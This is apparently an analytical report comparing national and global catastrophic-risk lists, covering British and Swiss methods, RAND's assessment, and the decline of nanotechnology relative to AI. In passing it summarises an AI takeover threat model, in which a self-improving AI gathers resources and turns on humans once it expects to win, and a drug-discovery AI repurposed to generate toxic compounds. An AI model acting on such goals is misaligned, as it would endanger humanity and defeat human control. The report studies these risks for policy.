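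The pandemic scenario involves "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic from an unknown pathogen. The guide does not distinguish between natural and engineered pathogens. A deliberate release could also fall under one of the three entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, so no single score reflects officials' concern about engineered disease.

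The UK government counts AI as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. AI is therefore not on the grid, which is for "acute" risks that are sudden and need an emergency response. The government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 risks in seven themes. One theme is biosecurity, and another is technology and cyber security, which includes the use and capability of AI, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies.

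In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent member of parliament, asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 edition already referred to AI as a chronic risk, according to the parliamentary record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The new entries the government highlighted in July cover failures of digital systems, attacks on data infrastructure and water systems, and interference in democracy, but not loss of control.

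Britain classes AI as a chronic risk, but the officials responsible for each acute risk must still show how chronic risks could make it worse. The guide's example is AI automating cyberattacks and making them easier to launch. Britain therefore treats AI as a risk driver, as UNDRR's hazard study did. This approach suits slow changes, such as growing dependence on automated systems, much better than it suits loss of control, because an AI system that escaped its operators could cause an emergency within days. Pandemics also have slow causes, such as the destruction of animal habitats, but officials still score the outbreak as an event.

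The British method can also be used to score AI. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how Australian researchers used it to assess five national-scale threats from general-purpose AI, including AI agents that act unreliably. The researchers consulted 64 experts in AI and governance, and concluded that existing regulators had most AI risks under control but that protection against the threats to national security was inadequate. Such a panel would have to guess many of the probabilities, but its guesses would at least let ministers compare the risks of AI with those of a flood.

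### Switzerland converts damage into francs

Switzerland's method goes further towards a common measure. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes three versions of each hazard, called "significant", "major" and "extreme", but experts assess only the major one in detail. In Delphi workshops of 6 to 25 people, they estimate how often the event would happen and how much damage it would do on 12 indicators, from deaths to loss of confidence in the government.

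The office converts all 12 into Swiss francs. A death counts as CHF 7.4 million and a life-threatening injury as CHF 500,000. A day without an essential service such as drinking water counts as CHF 500 for each person affected. Adding these amounts gives the total damage $D$, and if the event happens on average once in $T$ years, the expected yearly loss is

$$\frac{D}{T}$$

The office's French-language *Rapport sur l'analyse nationale des risques* (2026) gives three examples.

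| Scenario | About once in | Total damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 30 years | CHF 100–300 billion | CHF 8.8 billion |
| Electricity outage | 30 years | CHF 3–10 billion | CHF 260 million |
| Earthquake | 1,200 years | CHF 100–300 billion | CHF 130 million |

The pandemic has the largest expected loss of any hazard that nobody causes on purpose. An outage is about as frequent but does far less damage, and an earthquake that does as much damage is far rarer. The Swiss estimate of one pandemic every 30 years implies about a 16% chance of one within five years. This is within Britain's 5–25% band, although the British scenario assumes a larger outbreak.

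Expected losses avoid much of the distortion in the example of A and B, but Switzerland's figures can still understate a very large disaster. The highest class for deaths is "over 10,000". If experts choose that class without giving a specific number, the office uses 17,000. A disaster that killed a million people could then count the same as one that killed 17,000.

The choice of scenario probably matters more. In the Swiss pandemic scenario, a new influenza virus infects a quarter of the population and kills 0.2% of those infected, or about 4,500 people in a country of nine million. At CHF 7.4 million each, those deaths account for about CHF 33 billion, so most of the damage comes from illness, shortages and other losses. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the Swiss would cost about CHF 6.7 trillion in deaths alone. Even if it happened only about once in 750 years, its expected yearly loss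 would match that of the official scenario.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 1.8%, or roughly once in 4,300 years. If Switzerland lost the same share of its people as the rest of the world, the expected loss from those deaths would be about CHF 1.5 billion a year. That is much less than for the influenza scenario, but six times the figure for electricity outages, which rank fourth on the Swiss list. The Federal Office for Civil Protection outlines extreme events but calls them barely conceivable in Switzerland and leaves their losses out of its totals. The meteorite in its assessment is 20 metres across, which is big enough to damage a region but far too small to threaten humanity.

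### Why the Swiss list has no engineered pandemic

Several of the 44 Swiss hazards involve dangerous biological agents. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026) briefly describes a release of smallpox at a trade fair, an anthrax letter, a ricin poisoning and a laboratory accident with a SARS virus, among others. None of these is a pandemic. The smallpox outbreak ends within 90 days, and the laboratory virus infects many people but does not spread out of control. A designed virus that caused a worldwide epidemic would match neither the attack scenarios, which are too small, nor the pandemic scenario, which is natural influenza.

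The office also assesses attacks differently. It thinks there is too little past experience to estimate their probability, so experts judge their plausibility from the intentions and abilities of possible attackers and the feasibility of the attack. The office plots the results on a separate chart. Judging plausibility avoids inventing a precise figure, but without a probability nobody can calculate an expected loss or use the results to decide whether an extra franc should go towards preventing a smallpox attack or preparing for influenza.

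The 44 hazards do not include AI, nanotechnology or surveillance. The Federal Office for Civil Protection discusses AI as part of wider trends. It says that combining AI, robotics and biotechnology brings opportunities and considerable risks, and that automation could make infrastructure easier to monitor but more exposed to failures and targeted cyberattacks. The office consulted the World Economic Forum's 2025 report when compiling its hazard catalogue, so it is unlikely to have overlooked AI. Its criteria favour events that have already caused a disaster, in Switzerland or abroad, or that could plainly trigger one requiring an emergency response.

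The participants in the Swiss analysis were also very different from the researchers behind most catastrophic-risk lists. Of the 265 participants, 68% worked in the public sector, 26% in the private sector and only 6% in academia. Their decision to rank pandemics first therefore gives fairly independent support to the researchers' concern about disease. The absence of AI from their ranking is weaker evidence against the researchers' concern about AI, because nobody asked the participants to judge an AI scenario.

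Some changes to the Swiss list reflect successful prevention. The 2020 edition included an attack on a train carrying dangerous goods. Since then, railways have slowed trains with chlorine tankers and manufacturers have made the tanks stronger, so the office no longer considered the scenario possible and dropped it.

### Global catastrophes in a national budget

Graham and colleagues (2025) applied the Swiss method to Australia and found that some global catastrophes carried a larger expected annual harm than floods or fires, which suggests what a register might show if it included such catastrophes. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites their estimates of Australia's losses as about $4.45 billion for pandemics and $3.58 billion for nuclear war. The nuclear figure deserves less confidence than an estimate for floods because it must depend on a judgement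 about the probability of war, and the Swiss office avoids such judgements for deliberate acts.

The general conclusion does not need precise probabilities. Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy group, made an illustrative calculation from historical records. Floods killed 1,859 people between 1900 and 2015, or about 16 a year, and bushfires killed about 7.5 a year between 1901 and 2011. A catastrophe that killed a million Australians would match the yearly toll from floods if its annual probability were

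$$\frac{16}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.0016\%$$

or about once in 62,500 years. Someone who wants to leave such catastrophes out on grounds of expected deaths therefore has to argue that they are even rarer than that. A better argument for leaving some of them out is that a national government may be able to do little about them. Australia can build levees but cannot disarm the nuclear powers, although it could still store food for a nuclear winter.

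Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) made a similar complaint about New Zealand's government in *New government document on hazards*. They praised its draft briefing for its coverage of earthquakes, tsunamis and solar storms, but criticised it for neglecting AI, which they thought could cause catastrophes including engineered pandemics. They also wanted it to cover nuclear winters and volcanic eruptions large enough to block sunlight around the world.

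International bodies have also overlooked some risks. In a 2020 paper, Boyd and Wilson reported that nuclear war accounted for more than two thirds of the mentions of existential risks in the United Nations' digital library, with very little about any other risk. By 2024 the United Nations was asking about AI and biological risks in its own survey, so its attention had at least widened.

In the Joint Research Centre's 2024 study of imagined futures, experts judged three risks potentially existential, including AI surpassing human abilities. Civil protection offices usually base their scenarios on past events, so they would have had trouble finding this risk, which has no precedent.

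### The American assessment

A 2022 law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, requires the United States to assess global catastrophic risks specifically, looking 30 years ahead. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked a research centre that RAND runs for the department to help. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the resulting report, covers six hazards. The law has a single item for emerging technologies, but RAND's team gave AI its own entry, included synthetic biology under pandemics and gave nanotechnology no entry.

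| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Appears to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Pandemics | No single figure; human behaviour raises it | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| Nuclear war | This century, from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable | Rising |
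| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Rising |
| Asteroids and comets | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of objects near Earth | Steady or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that they erupt, limited on timing and global effects | Steady or falling |

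The four rising risks all depend on what people do. Willis and colleagues attribute changes in risk to the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and interactions among the hazards. They conclude that overall global catastrophic risk has increased in recent years and will probably keep rising.

They chose not to focus on probabilities, and give them only where they think an estimate is feasible. The table shows how difficult estimating can be. Geologists can count past eruptions, but published estimates for nuclear war range from almost nothing to more than 80%. Spread evenly over the century, 80% would be about 8% in five years, so the estimates run from Britain's lowest likelihood band to its second highest. Leaders' decisions can also change the danger quickly, so any single figure goes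 out of date. For AI, the likelihood depends on choices about safety and use that people have not yet made.

RAND's main chart uses the geographic extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence, instead of likelihood and impact. It separates artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals from AI's effects on existing dangers, and intentional pandemics from natural ones. These distinctions are useful because the evidence is much stronger for some risks than for others. Health officials know a good deal about how natural diseases spread from animals to people, but they have no record of an engineered pandemic.

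Willis and colleagues describe two kinds of harm from AI. It could worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which makes it a risk driver. It could also destabilise governments, economies and critical infrastructure, or leave humans without control over their own future, which makes it a hazard. The measures they list include human oversight of important decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They list no measures for response and recovery because they consider the possible outcomes too uncertain.

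In government assessments of pandemic risk, unsafe experiments and deliberate misuse of technology could cause an outbreak, while better science could make one less severe. A government can therefore prepare without knowing where the next pathogen will come from, by developing vaccines and treatments faster and building trust in the institutions that would lead the response.

They recommend that governments make detailed plans for risks with adequate evidence, and they want a larger federal research programme to reduce the uncertainty about the others. Spending on research first is reasonable when nobody knows which plan would work. But a danger can be serious even when the evidence for it is weak, and the most convincing evidence of an engineered pandemic would be the pandemic itself. Their advice to adapt planning to uncertainty that research cannot resolve is therefore especially important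 for engineered pathogens and AI.

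## Why nanotechnology fell off most lists while AI rose

RAND's six hazards include AI but not nanotechnology. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first among sudden causes of extinction, three places above badly programmed superintelligence. The 2008 Oxford poll ranked the two equally, and the Global Challenges Foundation gave each its own entry in 2015. Nobody had achieved atomically precise manufacturing when Bostrom wrote, and nobody has since, so no single event explains why most list-makers stopped including nanotechnology.

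### Grey goo and desktop arsenals

The fear goes back to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. In his example, each machine takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. Ten hours contain 36 such periods, by which time one machine would have become

$$2^{36} \approx 69 \text{ billion}$$

The machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of materials first. Machines that could use living things as material might not run out until they had consumed the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

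Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wider audience in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 essay in Wired magazine. He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so the harm from a single accident or attack could multiply. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous work.

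Bostrom worried more about attacks than accidents. He argued that a destructive replicator would probably be much easier to build than a defence against it, which would have to work like an immune system for the whole planet. Regulators would have little to look for, since making replicators requires neither rare isotopes nor a large factory. He also cited an argument that countries with this technology would have strong reasons to keep building weapons and to strike first in a crisis.

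In 2004 Drexler himself argued against part of this picture. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix pointed out that useful production does not need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could contain vast numbers of tiny machines, all fixed in place and dependent on supplied chemicals and instructions. It could even make the parts for another factory, but its machines could not move about, live off natural materials or evolve. Someone could still build a replicator that did all these things, but only on purpose, with great difficulty and for little gain. Phoenix and Drexler thought ordinary weapons a greater concern, because they would be easier to make and governments would want to pay for them.

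Armstrong took a similar view in the nanotechnology chapter of *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*. He set grey goo aside because it plays no part in atomically precise manufacturing, and because people could detect replicators spreading on a large scale and fight them. He mainly feared that small groups could quickly make large arsenals of drones or cruise missiles. If the technology also made it easy to extract uranium and separate its isotopes, they might make nuclear bombs. Countries that could manufacture everything at home might stop trading with one another, which he thought would make wars more common.

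Armstrong cited the first 3D-printed gun, made in 2013, as a sign of what people would do with atomically precise manufacturing. The gun is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show whether the technology is feasible. Armstrong was also unsure that the technology would transform the economy, since industry made up only about 30% of world output.

The change of mechanism matters for lists of existential risks because Bostrom's replicators could kill everyone directly, while Armstrong's arsenals could cause terrible wars that he thought likely to end in extinction only in the long run, if civilisation collapsed and the survivors failed to rebuild. Nanotechnology already seemed much less of a direct extinction threat before the lists dropped it.

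### The World Economic Forum's changing entry

The World Economic Forum's first global risks report, in 2006, listed nanotechnology among the technological risks, along with electromagnetic fields, pervasive computing and the convergence of technologies, according to a retrospective in the 2025 edition. Nanotechnology and a breakdown of critical information infrastructure were the only technological risks among the 23 core risks in the Forum's *Global Risks 2007*, which had no entry for AI.

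Even in 2008, the Forum's experts ranked the danger well below most of the other core risks for both severity and likelihood, according to Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology risks assessed by the World Economic Forum* (2008).

The entry also came to refer to the toxicity of nanoparticles rather than to arsenals or grey goo. When the Forum introduced pollution as a risk in 2009, it included nanoparticles from paint, cosmetics and healthcare. Andrew Maynard, who chaired the Forum's council on emerging technologies, noted in *Nanoparticle Toxicity dropped from the World Economic Forum Global Risks Report* (2011) that the Forum had replaced "nanoparticle toxicity" in January 2011 with a general entry on threats from new technologies. In *Addressing global risks requires more sophisticated thinking on new technologies* (2011), Maynard and Harper explained that the new category reflected growing concern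 about catastrophic harm from fields such as nanotechnology and synthetic biology. They also worried that naive views of new technologies could hold back progress.

A year later nanotechnology had its own entry again. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2012* lists nanotechnology's "unintended consequences", and *Global Risks 2013* lists "unforeseen consequences" of nanotechnology among its 50 risks. The entry was gone by 2025, although that year's chapter on pollution discussed nanoplastics, fragments so small that people may inhale or absorb them.

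The Forum's editors were rearranging their categories when nanotechnology left the list in 2011 and returned in 2012, so these changes almost certainly don't reflect changes in the danger itself. Part of what they moved was also a concern about toxic particles. The early Forum reports are therefore weak evidence that business leaders and officials ever shared Bostrom's fears.

### The Global Challenges Foundation after 2015

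The Global Challenges Foundation's reports show the decline more clearly, because its 2015 chapter was definitely about atomically precise manufacturing. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* moved the subject to a two-page article outside the main risks, between pieces on gamma-ray bursts and quantum computing. In it, Ben Snodin of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote that present-day nanotechnology posed no global catastrophic risk and that the mature form was probably at least decades away, if it ever came.

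Snodin nevertheless described several severe dangers. Individuals might be able to make highly destructive weapons from household materials. Tiny drones could report continuously on everyone's activities and help a global totalitarian regime stay in power. Other lists include surveillance because of this same political danger. Nanotechnology could also speed up the development of AI by improving computers and brain research. But cheap, precise manufacturing might also bring benefits, such as better solar panels and early detection of dangerous pathogens.

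By the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), nanotechnology had disappeared and the AI entry had narrowed.

| Edition | Nanotechnology | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Own chapter | Mainly extremely intelligent AI | Own chapter, as synthetic biology |
| 2021 | Short article outside the main risks | Human-level AI, development races, bias, autonomous weapons | Part of biological warfare and pandemics |
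| 2026 | No entry | Military decision-making | No entry for pandemics |

In 2015 Armstrong feared machines that were too capable to control. An AI with human-level skills might improve its own design, quickly become far more intelligent and gather resources for whatever goal it had. Unless that goal described the survival and value of humanity in exhaustive detail, the AI might build a world without people. He considered this risk unique because it was more likely to end in extinction than in a smaller disaster. He reasoned that an AI would turn on humans only if it expected to win, and that an AI able to bring down civilisation could also kill the survivors.

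The 2021 chapter kept the heading "artificial intelligence" and the problem of matching an AI's goals to human values. But it also covered fake news, discrimination, autonomous weapons and the many AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 that were not good enough for hospitals to use. A reader comparing only the 2015 and 2021 headings would miss most of this change.

In the 2026 edition, Denise Garcia, a professor of political science, writes about software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. These systems can fail in situations unlike their training data, and officers under time pressure may trust them anyway. The gravest danger is in nuclear command, where a false alarm could leave leaders only minutes to decide. Armstrong chiefly feared an extraordinarily competent AI, whereas Garcia fears armed forces relying on AI that makes mistakes. Her remedies include human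 control over weapons and greater openness between armed forces, which would do little to stop a superhuman system with the wrong goals.

Leaving a risk off a list is weak evidence that the risk is small. In the same edition, the foundation dropped pandemics as well as nanotechnology, only a few years after COVID-19 had killed millions of people.

### Which explanations have evidence

Slow technical progress is the best-supported explanation. In 2007 the Forum's experts judged the risk unchanged because nobody had made a major scientific discovery. Armstrong wrote in 2015 that there were many designs for atomically precise manufacturing but no available way to build them. The closest he could report was an artificial molecular device that assembled peptides, the short chains from which proteins are made. A decade later, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review mentions the technology only as an example of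 what future science might bring.

But slow progress cannot fully explain this, because human-level AI also seemed decades away. The foundation's 2021 report gave AI a full chapter even though the median expert it cited put the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 50%. People could, however, see AI improving. Armstrong had already cited a computer's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google's self-driving car as reasons for renewed interest in human-like AI, and nanotechnology had no comparable successes.

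Another possibility is that list-makers now count the danger of nanotechnology under AI. Armstrong's AI chapter mentions the risks of "the technologies that AIs would make possible", which could include nanotechnology. But neither the foundation nor the Forum gives this as a reason for dropping nanotechnology. There is much better evidence that the Forum absorbed it into pollution and new technologies in general.

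Nanotechnology also lost advocates. Drexler helped with the 2015 report but later worked mainly on AI, and the Future of Humanity Institute, where he, Armstrong and Snodin had worked, closed in 2024. The closure came too late to explain the demotion in 2021, when one of the institute's own researchers wrote the article, but it may have made nanotechnology's return to the lists less likely.

Mirror bacteria show how much advocates can matter. Immune systems recognise many molecules by their shape, much as a glove fits only one hand, so they might fail to notice a bacterium built from mirror-image molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack it either. If it could find enough food that has no left- or right-handed form, it could spread through the environment. The fear behind grey goo was similar, that something could copy itself and have no natural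 enemies.

Nanotechnology has had no renewal of concern like the one mirror bacteria brought to biotechnology. Nobody has built mirror bacteria, and the biologists who called for a halt in 2024 thought that doing so would take at least a decade, but the danger quickly entered the discussion of catastrophic risk. Some of those biologists had worked towards mirror life themselves, so they could describe a plausible route to it and had little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own field. Most lists also already included biotechnology, so list-makers could add the new concern without creating an entry.

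The subject's poor reputation may have discouraged people too. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly that machines could not place atoms one by one as Drexler imagined, because their fingers would be too big and too sticky. Many people knew the subject only through grey goo. Armstrong complained that a 2013 briefing for the United States Congress covered the safety of nanomaterials and American competitiveness but ignored war, the disruption of trade and replicators. These omissions do not show that embarrassment was the reason. Reputation is unlikely to be the main cause, because list-makers still included nanotechnology in 2008 and 2015, after Smalley made his criticisms in the early 2000s.

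### Entries without a rule for removal

Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 rule was to drop risks that people had sufficiently reduced. Nobody had taken any measure that made nanotechnology safer, so the rule did not cover it. The foundation demoted it anyway and gave no reason apart from Snodin's remark about timing.

The 2021 report says the foundation chose its risks using historical evidence and scientific data. Applied strictly, that test would exclude any technology that does not yet exist, including human-level AI. The introduction says the report covers ten key risks, but only eight have their own chapters, and it refers to emerging "technologies" in a category that contains only AI. The wording may be left over from an earlier edition with more entries. The foreword to the 2026 report simply calls its five risks today's most threatening.

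The Forum expects to keep rearranging its technological risks as technology changes, but it has not published criteria for removing one. The Swiss civil protection office did better by explaining why it dropped the attack on a chlorine train from its list. Other list-makers could easily add a similar explanation for each entry they remove, so that readers know whether the danger had shrunk, moved to another heading or merely seemed too distant. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) reports that the foundation now publishes only every two years, so an omission may go unexplained for some time.

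The Council for the Human Future has the opposite problem, because its method would never lead it to remove nanotechnology. It lists technologies that lack oversight, so decades without a breakthrough don't count against including it. Cribb recently changed the example to "nanopollution", which is easier to defend, but only because it refers to a milder risk that the Forum had listed under pollution in 2009.

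The Commission's 2020 version may use wording from older lists. It named both nanotechnology and electromagnetic radiation, and the Forum had listed nanotechnology and electromagnetic fields in 2006. That could be a coincidence, but the pairing is unusual on a list of threats to civilisation.

### Would faster research be a reason to restore it?

Snodin thought it prudent to prepare for unexpectedly rapid progress in nanotechnology, as for other unlikely events with very severe effects. He proposed that arms control institutions have enough scientific expertise to notice new dangers from it. Progress in AI strengthens his argument. AI has improved faster than the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected, and ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that it could speed up other sciences. Mature nanotechnology could therefore arrive sooner than a 2021 estimate that put it decades away.

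The Forum's 2025 report describes how researchers took an AI system for discovering medicines and trained it to look for toxic molecules instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 compounds at least as toxic as a sample nerve agent. The Forum adds that turning new toxic substances into weapons would take considerable further expertise. The same difficulty applies to nanotechnology, and it is the best argument against restoring the entry now. Armstrong already had plenty of designs in 2015 but no way to build them, and AI may help less with slow laboratory work than with calculation.

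A simple model shows how much this matters. If $D$ is the number of years of design work still needed at today's pace, $L$ the number of years of laboratory work, and AI makes design $s$ times faster, the total time is

$$T = L + \frac{D}{s}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that mature nanotechnology is 40 years away, with 25 years of design and 15 of laboratory work. If AI made design ten times faster, the wait would fall to 17.5 years, but faster design alone could not bring it below 15. The danger would still be outside the Forum's ten-year horizon. Both 17.5 and 40 years fall within a list that covers the whole century, so "decades away" is a poor reason for leaving nanotechnology off such a list. Robots that also sped up the laboratory work would shorten the wait further.

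Restoring the nanotechnology entry could also count the same scenario twice. If an AI system developed the technology and used it against people, most list-makers would already include the disaster under AI. Armstrong also noted that a safe and extremely intelligent AI could help combat most of the other risks on his list. A separate entry is most useful for the case where people, with or without AI's help, develop cheap manufacturing and use it to arm themselves. Preventing that would require arms control even if every AI system did exactly what its owners wanted.

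Lists that look a century ahead could reasonably keep nanotechnology on a watch list below the main entries, much as the foundation did in 2021. The Forum's experts tied their 2007 judgement to the absence of a major discovery, which implies a suitable test for moving nanotechnology up to the main entries. A machine that could reliably build complex objects from individual molecules, including most of its own parts, would be such a discovery.

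## Comparing the lists side by side

Other people have compared risk lists, and their results depend on what they chose to record. Rumtin Sepasspour, a former policy official in the Australian prime minister's department, identified the eight risks mentioned most often in books and reports. Neither nanotechnology nor surveillance was among them.

Sepasspour used the count in *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) to argue that governments should stop planning for one catastrophe at a time, because the same measures often help against several. That argument needs a list of widely recognised dangers, but not a ranking by size. A count of mentions can't provide that ranking anyway, since an author can mention a danger in order to dismiss it.

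In *What could go wrong?*, Florian Jehn sorts lists by type, covering a broad catalogue of crises, the United Nations hazard study, the World Economic Forum's survey, a British defence forecast, books and reviews on global catastrophic risk, a horizon scan and several national assessments. He concludes that specialists worry most about nuclear threats, AI, pandemics and climate change. This is an informed reader's impression, as he has no rule for weighing a forecast against a survey. The defence forecast shows how much such a rule would matter. The UK Ministry of Defence thought AI would cause the most uncertainty up to 2055 but competition between global powers would have the most impact, so either could count as its top entry.

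*What could go wrong?* also lists Switzerland's national assessment as addressing AI. But in the 2026 edition, Swiss officials discuss AI only as part of wider trends and don't include it among the 44 hazards. Jehn may have used an edition that treats AI differently, or may have counted a discussion as coverage. If a comparison records only whether a list "covers" AI, readers can't tell a scored entry from a few paragraphs of background.

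### The World Academy's chart

The largest comparison is the World Academy of Art and Science's *The Risk Landscape Chart*. A working group at the academy, an international association of scholars, collected 37 reports and 11 books published between the late 1970s and 2026, and recorded the method and up to five leading risks for each. The group found that geopolitical instability, cybersecurity, climate change and AI appear in many reports, but it found no shared ranking of risks.

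Part of the reason is that the publications have different subjects. One is a survey of business leaders, who worry about supply chains and talent shortages. Another ranks countries by exposure to natural disasters, so its five "top risks" in the chart are the Philippines, Indonesia, India, Colombia and Mexico. Nobody could combine these with a list of threats to civilisation, even if their authors agreed about the world.

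The chart also includes rankings that are not in the original publications. The working group numbers entries that a publication ranked and uses bullets for the rest, but it numbers the five risks in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report. The foundation labels its chapters "Risk 1" to "Risk 5", but its foreword doesn't present them in order of danger. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2023) makes a ranking even less likely, because it lists near-Earth asteroids fourth and climate catastrophe fifth, which would be a strange order of importance for an organisation so concerned with the climate. AI's fourth place in the chart almost certainly only reflects chapter order.

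The chart's two World Economic Forum rows use different measures. The 2026 row ranks risks by severity over two years, while the 2025 row lists the risks that respondents thought most likely to cause a crisis that year. In the Forum's own figures, misinformation fell on both measures, from first to second over two years and from fourth to fifth for the year ahead. Because the chart mixes the two, misinformation seems to rise from fourth to second. AI appears in neither row, although it would have been in the 2026 row if the working group had used the ten-year ranking.

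AI is also missing from the five risks the chart gives for Toby Ord's book, although Ord considered it the most likely cause of existential catastrophe. Anyone who counted entries in that column would underestimate how many authors worry about AI. Nanotechnology appears once in the chart, in a comment on the 2008 volume that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, and surveillance does not appear. The working group also left out the Council for the Human Future's list, but it describes the 2024 roundtable in a separate directory, the World Academy of Art and Science's *Organizations Focusing on Existential Threats and Risks*.

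### Nine lists and four technologies

In the next table, "separate" means a technology has its own entry, and "bundled" means it shares an entry with other dangers. "Driver" means the list-makers treat it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Where two ranks or probabilities appear, they are in the same order as the horizons or groups in the last two columns.

| List | AI | Biotechnology | Nanotechnology | Surveillance | Harm threshold | Horizon | Who judged |
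|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council for the Human Future, 2024 | Bundled, unranked | Bundled, unranked | Bundled, unranked | Bundled, unranked | No number | None | Cribb |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | Separate, 0–10% | Separate, 0.01% | Separate | Driver of bad governance | Infinite impact, with a provisional test of two billion deaths | 100 years | Two authors, with expert workshops |
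| Ord, 2020 | Separate, 10% | Separate, 3.3% | No main entry | Bundled with authoritarian rule | Permanent loss of humanity's potential | To 2120 | One author |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Separate, 0.38% and 3% | Bundled with natural pathogens, 0.012% and 1.01% | Not in main results | Not in main results | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | To 2100 | Superforecasters and specialists |
| Stauffer and colleagues, 2023 | Driver | Bundled with pandemics | Absent | Absent | A tenth of humanity | Open-ended | 254 survey responses |
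| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | Separate, unranked | Bundled with pandemics | Absent | Absent | Significant harm or setback to civilisation worldwide | Next decade | RAND researchers |
| United Nations, 2024 | Bundled, 17th of 28 | Bundled, 11th | Absent | Absent | Harm to a large part of humanity | To 2050 | 1,111 survey responses |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Separate, military uses only | No entry of its own | Absent | Absent | Threat to human life, no number | Present day | The foundation, with invited authors |
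| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Separate, 30th and 5th of 33 | Bundled, 33rd and 25th | Absent | Bundled with censorship, 14th and 15th | Harm to a "significant proportion" of GDP, people or resources | 2 and 10 years | 1,105 people |

AI is in all nine lists and has its own entry in six. Biotechnology has its own entry in only two, but this is weak evidence of how much the list-makers fear it, because they can put an engineered virus under pandemics or weapons. Those categories existed long before anyone could design a virus, whereas AI has no obvious older category. Comparing headings alone therefore makes AI look more prominent than biotechnology even where the list-makers are equally worried about both.

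Only the Council's list and the foundation's 2015 list include nanotechnology as a main entry or part of one, while four of the lists include surveillance.

No two rows have the same threshold, horizon and judges, so a difference between two rows in the AI column could come from any of them.

### Changing one factor at a time

Pairs of rankings that differ in little except one factor are more informative. The best pair for judging the effect of time horizon is the World Economic Forum panel's two severity rankings, in which AI is 25 places higher over the longer horizon. Respondents expected almost every risk to become more severe, so AI climbed because they expected it to worsen more than most. The exception was geoeconomic confrontation, which they expected to ease and which fell from first place to 19th.

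The choice of horizon can move AI from near the bottom of a list to near the top, but a longer horizon does not always raise the rank of technological risks. Frontier technologies, the entry that includes biotechnology, rose eight places, while surveillance fell by one. The two lists don't show whether AI ranked low in the short term because respondents thought its harms were distant or because they counted them under other entries. They also can't be used to predict rankings that cover a century, since the longer period is only ten years.

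The 2022 forecasting tournament similarly isolates the effect of the harm threshold. The same superforecasters, considering the same period, ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe but below it as a cause of extinction. This reversal shows that the ranking depends on how deadly the superforecasters believe each danger to be. The comparison does not test whether those beliefs are right.

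The effect of who answers is harder to isolate. AI specialists and superforecasters in the same tournament answered the same question in the same months, but the specialists put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. The groups differed in knowledge of AI, forecasting record, ties to effective altruism and willingness to stay until the end, and any of these could explain the gap.

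AI came first for extinction in both groups, but pathogens and nuclear weapons swapped places below it. This comparison of ranks has its own weakness. The specialists' figures come from a different panel for each subject, so no single group of specialists gave the resulting order. If all specialists overrated their own subjects, but some more than others, the order could be wrong even as a summary of their opinions.

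In the World Economic Forum's panel, respondents under 30 ranked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons 10th among risks over the next ten years, while the whole panel ranked them 20th. The under-30 group had at most 139 people, so if individual scores vary as much within it as in the whole panel, the standard error of its average score is nearly three times the whole panel's. Some of the ten-place difference could therefore be chance, especially in the middle of the ranking, where scores are close together.

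The Global Challenges Foundation's lists of 2015 and 2026 make the weakest comparison. They should show the effects of time and purpose, but the authors, method and number of entries also changed. The 2022 edition helps to date some of the changes. It still had chapters on pandemics and supervolcanoes, placed biological warfare under weapons of mass destruction, and included a chapter on global population size, which Pamlin and Armstrong had rejected as a subject in 2015. The foundation had evidently changed its rules for inclusion before it shortened the list.

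Some evidence suggests that purpose mattered. In the conclusion to the 2026 report, staff at the Global Challenges Foundation describe their long-term goal as a fairer and more effective system of global governance. They also mention partners who study planetary boundaries, map links between nuclear, cyber and space weapons, or campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. These subjects closely match the report's chapters on the environment, weapons and military AI.

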